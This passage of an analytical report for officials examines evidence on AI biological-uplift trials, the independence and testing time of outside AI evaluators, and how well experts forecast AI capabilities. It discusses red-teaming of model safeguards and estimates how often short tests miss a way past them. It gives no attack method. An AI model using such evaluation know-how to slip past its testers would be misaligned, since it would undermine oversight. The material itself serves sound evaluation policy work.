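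The choice of questions also put the internet group at a disadvantage. SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so people who had only the web were bound to do badly on the virology test. In the laboratory, the internet group had videos that taught much of what they needed. One of Zhang and colleagues' own results points the same way. On a long virology task, they gave all the participants a published paper that contained the key information, and the internet group scored 58.2% while the AI group scored 53.4%. (They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so the comparison isn't clean.)

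The participants may also have differed in how well they used AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience testing AI models or writing prompts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture can be the quickest way to describe a failed experiment. However, heavier users of AI were no more likely to grow cells successfully, so more practice with the models might not have changed the result much.

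An official can conclude from the computer-based study that a beginner with AI can often get answers that used to require an expert. The laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 such answers were not enough for most beginners to complete the practical work.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting around the models' safeguards. The companies have since changed those safeguards, so this finding may no longer hold.

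### What a trial costs

According to the METR essay, the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per participant. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Trials are not much more expensive than good benchmarks. The essay puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on later models, but it loses much of its value once models outscore the experts, which now tends to happen within months. Finding people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than cost.

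The essay proposes running a trial about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use on each model in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so including several models in one trial adds little to the total. This schedule seems sensible for models that a company keeps on its own computers, because the company can strengthen the safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. It does not work for open-weight models such as Beam. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, so the evidence has to come before the release.

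Besides finding well-matched experts, the organisers of trials on trained people must decide what counts as success. This is difficult when the work is new research, because there is no established procedure to compare it with.

### What experts do inside a test

Benchmark scores depend on expert judgment, because experts choose the topics, write the questions and agree on the answers. Those answers may sometimes be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Either the models were making the same mistake or the experts had made one, and the score can't show which. As models improve, mistakes in the key may account for a larger share of their apparent errors, so someone needs to keep checking the key.

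A test may also need other experts to mark the answers. In SecureBio's World-Class Biology benchmark, models write free-form answers, and experts wrote a marking guide for each question. Reflection had three AI models apply the guide and took a majority vote. The markers were versions of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. All three were also among the 13 models being compared, so each helped to mark its own answers. An official could ask a biologist to re-mark a sample of the answers with the models' names removed.

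In the laboratory trial, instruments took most of the measurements, but people decided what counted as success. After the last session, the organisers lowered the amount of virus required, because the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have favoured either, but the 5.2% and 6.6% results depend partly on the threshold they chose. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also commented on the design and had to approve publication.

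Someone must then decide how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a meaningful amount for novices. A trial has now shown how few beginners succeed without AI, which would make an increase of 15 percentage points easier to interpret. But an official deciding whether to block a release would still need the other estimates in Righetti's calculation.

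Developers can also choose a comparison that makes their model look safe. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", although the model scored more than twice as high as experts on the virology questions. Under Reflection's framework, "Limited" means that a model adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. Each model in a series could be slightly better than the last and still receive that rating, even if together they raised the risk a great deal. An official should ask for the same comparison for every model, such as what novices can do with the internet alone.

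## Checking whether an outside evaluator is independent

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and often needs the developer's computing power, documents and staff time. The developer can therefore shape the report, even if the evaluator is honest and skilled. Before relying on such a report, an official can ask six questions.

| Question | Why it matters |
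|---|---|
| Who pays? | An evaluator that lives on a developer's money may lose it by reporting bad news. |
| Who grants access? | A developer that can refuse access next time has some hold over what the evaluator writes now. |
| How long did testing last? | It takes time to find a hidden ability or a way around the safeguards. |
| Who chose the method? | A developer may prefer tests on which its model looks safe. |
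| Who may publish? | If the developer must approve the report, readers may never see the worst findings. |
| What was left out? | A model can pass every test it took and still be dangerous in some other way. |

Few current evaluations would get a good answer to all six questions. When an answer is poor, the official has to work out which of the evaluator's conclusions are still reliable.

### The AEF-1 standard

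Some evaluators have agreed on a standard they think tests should meet, AEF-1, which comes from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the standard sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes a list of questions about how the evaluation ran and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

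SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published the rules it follows to meet that standard. It asks for model versions close to what the public will get, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training, since an attacker may find a way around both. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information to remove, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

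These rules bind only the evaluator. If a developer offers too little time or access, SecureBio can still do the evaluation as long as its report discloses the shortfall. AEF-1 is therefore most useful for finding out how good an evaluation was, and officials still have to read the disclosure even when an evaluator follows the standard.

### Checking the developer's work or testing afresh

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, the evaluator checks the developer's own tests by rerunning them, reviewing their design or asking whether the results support the developer's conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator tests the model with methods it chooses, which can include trying to defeat the safeguards.

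Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 30% on a quiz about laboratory protocols, and concludes that the model could not help anyone make a virus. An evaluator who reruns the quiz might find a marking error and a true score of 45%. Another who reviews the design might object that the quiz tests general microbiology. Neither would discover that the model is excellent at working out why an experiment failed, because the quiz doesn't test that skill, but an evaluator who uses a different test might.

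Confirming a developer's result is still worthwhile, especially when the score falls just below a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that rerunning a test properly may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking guide, which evaluators often struggle to get. Reviewing the test's design requires only documents, but it can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test.

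The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outside experts add skills or staff to the developer's own testing. A company with no virologists should hire some, but they would be helping with the company's test rather than checking it. When a developer says that it "worked with outside experts", an official should ask which of the two the experts did.

Evaluators who use their own methods usually have to reveal their questions to the developer, because they test the model through the developer's computers. The developer receives every prompt in readable form and could, in principle, train its next model on those prompts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or results. SecureBio partly addresses this by keeping a separate set of tasks that it shares with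 nobody. If a model does much better on the other tasks, those tasks have probably leaked.

A pilot in August 2026 tried to solve the problem technically. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the non-profit AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google was never allowed to see, while Google kept its own secrets from AVERI. The method relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a computer chip certifies the software running on it. The pilot is only a promising start, because everyone still had to trust Google for part of the process and the pilot could not verify everything.

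### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, which preceded the GPT-6.2 Astra of November 2026, gives an example of limited testing time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days. SecureBio's disclosure notes that, according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

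The 20-day figure comes from evaluators, who have an interest in getting more time, and it is qualified by "often" because some narrow tests may need less. But four days is only a fifth of that figure. Such short access was not unusual. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for six weekdays in April 2026, and it had the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for only six weekdays before its final report. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

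Four days of testing can be enough to show that a model has an ability. If the model outscores virologists in that time, another three weeks of testing won't change that. Four days can also be enough to compare the model with earlier ones on the same benchmark, provided the settings were the same, because running a benchmark is mostly automated.

The test counts for less when it finds nothing, as with any red team. Suppose one in every 200 attempts to get around a model's safeguards would succeed, and a team can make 20 attempts a day. In four days it makes 80 attempts, and its chance of at least one success is

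$$1 - 0.995^{80} \approx 33\%$$

In 20 days the evaluator makes 400 attempts and has about an 87% chance of finding the loophole. The shorter test would miss it two times out of three. The real difference may well be larger, since testers improve as they learn which approaches look promising.

An official can therefore cite a test like this as evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do at least what the test showed, but not as evidence that the model is safe. The parts that SecureBio dropped from its plan count as untested, even if the other results look good.

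Other tests have left out the safeguards that users would meet. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio assessed the biology safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only after the model's limited release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's involvement is therefore not evidence that the fix worked.

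Some omissions are sensible. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, advises evaluators to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test, but to report the model's configuration, their methods and the limits of their results. A biologist who finds a prompt that produces a dangerous protocol is right to withhold the prompt, but readers still need to know that it exists.

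### Access and the right to publish

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the teams and choose which staff they talk to. OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine has a conflict of its own, which it discloses: its parent company has sued OpenAI.)

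The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive. He thinks OpenAI picked credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, though he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

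Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a real protection because readers would know that something was missing, though they might not learn what it was.

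Developers have legitimate secrets, and evaluators who see them could pass them to a rival. But the information a company most wants to protect can be what readers need to judge the risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The report relies on two unnamed people, and both companies dispute parts of it. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

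The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how access can influence a report without censorship. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They stand by the findings and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

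According to Reuters, the evaluators said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. The worry was reasonable, because a harsher report might mean no investigation next time. An official should assume that other evaluators feel the same pressure, and give more weight to the facts in such a report than to its tone.

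In September 2026 evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by the time Reuters described it in October. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* recounts that over 350 researchers and advocates had already signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for outside testing, which the leading companies' terms of service then prohibited. A researcher who tried to defeat a model's safeguards risked losing their account or being sued.

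Evaluators would gain from the conditions they are asking for, but so would readers of their reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this. In June, the EU was still asking experts how independent an evaluator should have to be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

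### Money and other ties

Many evaluators are small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. An evaluator can depend on these companies even if they don't pay it. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR has disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". According to NPR, it also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

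The consulting firm Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic. In mid-September Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access, would come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. An evaluation that damaged Anthropic's reputation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

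METR discloses more, but that doesn't show it is more compromised. Disclosing an incentive doesn't remove it, but does let readers look for its effects. An official assessing Accenture would want to know how much the other business is worth, whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on it, and who at Accenture can change their report.

Late disclosure can also mislead the people who build a test. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems reportedly did not know. Epoch disclosed the funding publicly in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the benchmark. Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors.

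OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the problems are no easier because OpenAI paid for them. But readers who saw the o3 score in December needed to know that OpenAI had most of the questions to judge the score properly. Some of the mathematicians might also have declined to take part if they had known.

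### Few people have the skill without such ties

Evaluators can reply that a rule against all ties would leave almost nobody to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. NPR also quotes an estimate that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it balances "required skills and potential bias".

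According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and big audit firms already have much of the expertise, so the problem is the lack of a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation, not a lack of talent. This is a good argument against leaving the work to developers, but a weaker answer to the concern about evaluators' ties, because METR and Apollo depend on developers for access.

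The reply holds for people's past jobs and friendships, which nobody can undo, but it is a much weaker defense of arrangements that a contract could change. OpenAI could have given SecureBio 20 days without anyone having to recruit another virologist. An official can therefore accept an evaluator who used to work for the developer and still object if the developer can veto the report. Where a personal tie is unusually close, a second evaluator could review the analysis. Academics and government agencies can also do some of this work, as the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel pointed out to NPR.

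### The same names on different studies

Because the field is small, studies that look separate often share authors. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, also co-wrote the 2025 survey in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated the risk from AI. Another of the survey's authors co-wrote the Virology Capabilities Test benchmark. An official who cited the survey, the trial and the benchmark as three independent sources would be overcounting the independent evidence.

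The overlap extends to the rules for reporting results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how developers should describe their chemical and biological tests. Its eight authors include two from SecureBio, two from METR and two from GovAI, including Righetti. SecureBio and GovAI also belong to a group that will monitor chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI for the European Commission, and SecureBio will supply the Commission with tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. If the Commission's results later agree with SecureBio's, that will partly be because both used the same questions.

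None of this suggests bad faith. The trial that Righetti helped lead found no significant effect of AI on its main measure, and someone trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to publish that result. Experts get asked to work on several projects about their subject, and their involvement probably improves each one.

But colleagues come to share assumptions about what matters. The benchmark, the trial and much of Righetti's risk estimate all concentrate on laboratory skill. If most attackers are held back by something else, such as getting materials or keeping a group together, all of this work could miss it in the same way. The researchers chose to focus on laboratory skill before they collected any data, which partly explains why their results are in agreement that it is important.

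Shared authorship matters less for measurements. Random assignment and blind assessment protected the Active Site trial's count of successes from its authors' opinions. Those opinions could still have affected which tasks the trial included and how the authors interpreted the result. On those points, an official should ask a virologist or security specialist who worked on none of these projects what they would have tested instead.

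## How well experts have predicted AI capabilities

In recent years, experts have expected AI models to reach high test scores later than they did, and have overestimated what people would achieve with AI. An official can partly correct for these errors, but needs to know whether a forecast is about a model's scores or about what people do with the model.

### Models beat the forecasts on tests

One of the largest forecasting errors was about AI's abilities in virology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI gained various abilities, and when AI would gain them. The experts included academics from leading molecular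 biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. The organisers and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists. The model matched the best team by April 2025, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late.

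A government that believed both answers would have expected a fivefold rise in risk but seen no urgent need to prepare. The experts thought preparation would help a lot. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards and the law required screening of DNA orders.

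The fact that o3 met the condition does not show that the current risk is 1.5%. The survey asked about a model that met it in early 2026, and the experts may have assumed that such a model would also be better than o3 at other things. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 people conducted after the o3 result. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. They may not have known about o3, or may have thought it mattered little.

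If someone predicts that AI will first pass a test in 2035, a model that passes sooner will show that the predicted date was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2035 is over. Until such forecasts come due, nearly all the ones known to be wrong will be those with dates that were too late.

Questions about a set date are a fairer test, because the answer can turn out too high or too low. The institute asked many such questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

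| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. Four in a row are stronger evidence, although they count as fewer than four separate tests because the same general progress in AI contributed to all of them. The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology across the board. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and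 0.60 million from experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Later forecasts about AI were also too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a demanding programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

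The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks reflects results on only a handful of problems. One reader commented that the hard set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The benchmark's organisers also change the problems over time, and models may do worse on a later set. The question counts the best score reached, so it can no longer resolve below 33%. The 2026 forecast was therefore still too low, though it is harder to judge by how much.

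The panel was similarly surprised in spring 2026, when it forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had occurred in less than three weeks, though the short interval partly reflects when METR happened to publish.

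### What mathematicians expected of FrontierMath

Mathematicians were surprised too, although few made predictions that anyone can score. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark of the same name and reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems. It also quoted two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had looked at some of the research-level problems.

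Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, basically the only way to solve them was for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, to work on them, perhaps with AI and algebra software. He was predicting that models would need a capable human partner, but he didn't specify how long "near term" was. Timothy Gowers said only that the problems he saw were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. He was describing how hard they are for people, not forecasting what AI could do.

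The mathematician Yang-Hui He helped write Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, after the first three tiers had launched. His *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls a general feeling at that launch that the three tiers would stay difficult for models for years and that scores would not exceed 5%. Within months, models were scoring between 10% and 25%. His recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded at the time, because people may remember the mood as more confident than it was.

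On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from about zero in April 2025 to about 10% that October and 90% by the summer of 2026. OpenAI claims 98% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

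Scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems that month and removed seven others (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Faulty problems can lower a good model's score, so part of the later rise may come from the corrections. But most of the roughly 50 problems needed no change, and models had solved almost none of those in early 2025 either.

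OpenAI's access to many of the problems doesn't seem to explain the rise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Forecasts about mathematical research can't be judged yet. Around the time of the launch, Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians, including Tao and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years.

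AI systems have since solved several well-known open problems. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Yang-Hui He writes that nearly all of these results were prompted by serious mathematicians who knew what to ask. He also concludes from the Tier 4 scores that AI can solve 90% of well-defined research problems automatically. That seems much too strong, because every Tier 4 problem has an exact answer that its author already knew.

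In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so they are harder than a typical research question. Even so, the result suggests that announced successes overstate what AI systems can do, since companies rarely announce how many problems their models failed to solve.

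In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. Mathematicians are still reviewing them, and Yang-Hui He writes that the results range from Fields Medal-level work to false claims. If most of the results are correct and the model had little guidance, Tao's forecast may already be wrong.

### People achieved less with AI than forecast

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the superforecasters' and virologists' median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the two.

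| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than the forecasters expected. Their evidence is stronger on how many novices succeeded than on how much AI helped. Overall, the median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, and the trial was too small to rule that out. The forecasters may have been roughly right about the ratio and wrong mainly about how rarely beginners succeed at all. (The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters expected.)

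Experts also overestimated how much AI would help skilled programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 software developers, who worked on large open-source projects they had each been working on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

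Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Machine-learning experts forecast a reduction of 38% and economists 39%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A job that takes two hours without AI would take about 73 minutes with it according to the economists' forecast, but about 143 minutes according to the measured result.

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered them up to $50 for an accurate prediction. Under its payment rule, a forecast of a 39% saving would earn about $18, and a forecast of no difference about $49. The confidence interval for the added time runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the whole interval is far from the forecasts. The result applies to experienced people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say it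 does not mean that AI is unhelpful in other settings or that later models would slow the same people down.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The raw figures suggest that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) warns that these figures are unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI.

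More developers now refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

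METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but cannot say by how much. The experts' forecast of a 38% or 39% time saving was wrong for early 2025, and nobody yet knows whether it was also wrong for 2026.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

A general tendency to underrate AI can't explain both errors, because it would have led forecasters to predict small benefits for the people in the trials as well as low test scores.

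The virologists seem to have overestimated novices. Their median forecast for the internet-only group, which worked without AI, was 30%, but the actual figure was 6.6%. They expected AI to add ten percentage points, close to the eight that the superforecasters expected, so most of their extra error on the AI group came from overestimating novices. This is understandable, because virologists usually meet novices who have chosen the subject and have a supervisor. But overestimating novices cannot explain the errors in the METR trial, in which experienced developers forecast their own work.

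Another possible explanation is that experts assume people will gain as much from AI as test results suggest. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which AI sped up artificial coding tasks by 21% and 56%, and the outside experts' forecasts were almost exactly halfway between those figures. Such tasks usually come with complete instructions and need little knowledge of an existing program, unlike work on a mature project. This explanation fits both trials, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers could test it by showing a model's benchmark scores to a random half of the forecasters before they predict a trial's result. If that half predicted larger gains, the scores would be part of the cause.

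Lack of feedback probably contributes to experts' errors too, and experience of the work doesn't make up for it. After METR's first trial, the developers still estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. They had worked with and without AI for months but had never seen a comparison of their times.

Forecasters do respond to results. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the Active Site trial, then asked them to predict a repeat with 2026 models. The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was now 7%, and half of the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5%. They may have relied too heavily on the first result. Even if nothing else changed, the success rate in a repeat of that size could differ by several percentage points by chance, and newer models might help much more.

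Feedback has not yet corrected forecasters' errors about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 2022 tournament in September 2025, and two months later its panel's forecasts about programming were again too cautious. Many of the panellists may not have read the analysis, so this is only a weak test of whether feedback helps.

Experts may also give too little weight to trends. In the tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than an algorithm that continued the existing trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend algorithm. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, so they do not prove that continuing the trend works well for predicting AI.

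In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would overtake people at theorem proving in 2030. He based the date on chess, where computers overtook people in the 1990s, and Go, where they did so in the 2010s. According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians thought the prediction was a joke because it rested on two data points, but it now looks too cautious.

An official can therefore start from the trend for a benchmark and ask the expert for a reason to depart from it. There have been too few trials of what people achieve with AI to show such a trend.

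### Whether superforecasters do better

Superforecasters gave lower forecasts for both the Active Site trial and the tournament's AI benchmarks. This made them the most accurate group on the trial's novices and less accurate than domain experts on the benchmarks. But in 2026 the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

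Over all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public.

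The differences between groups of forecasters on the Active Site trial were not statistically significant either. For the AI group, Parry and colleagues got a p-value of 0.065 when they compared virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, and 0.239 when they compared superforecasters' forecasts with those of both kinds of expert. Both are above the usual cut-off of 0.05, as were the p-values for the internet-only group. The researchers also drew repeated random samples from the forecasts. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, so that order is likely but far from certain.

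Even a clear difference would have been limited evidence of skill, because all 77 people were predicting the same trial. If 35% of the AI group had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters. A fair comparison would need many trials, ideally including some in which AI helped a lot.

Accuracy on short-term questions also does not settle whom to believe about catastrophes. The tournament showed no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their views on the long-term risks to humanity. Among the 15 people who best forecast the Active Site trial, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

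The trial result did little to change estimates of this risk. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a hypothetical future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Another trial could test whether AI now helps novices that much, but not whether the 0.7% estimate is right.

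## How trust in experts is manipulated or misplaced

Even when nobody lies, an expert with a good record can mislead an official if somebody with a stake in the answer chose the expert or chose which results the official would see. Much of the best evidence for this comes from courtrooms and the tobacco industry, where researchers have studied the problem for longer than they have in AI.

### Choosing the experts

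In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether experts' judgements shift towards whoever hires them. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for assessing sex offenders, in return for scoring some case files later. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back three weeks later to score files for $100 each.

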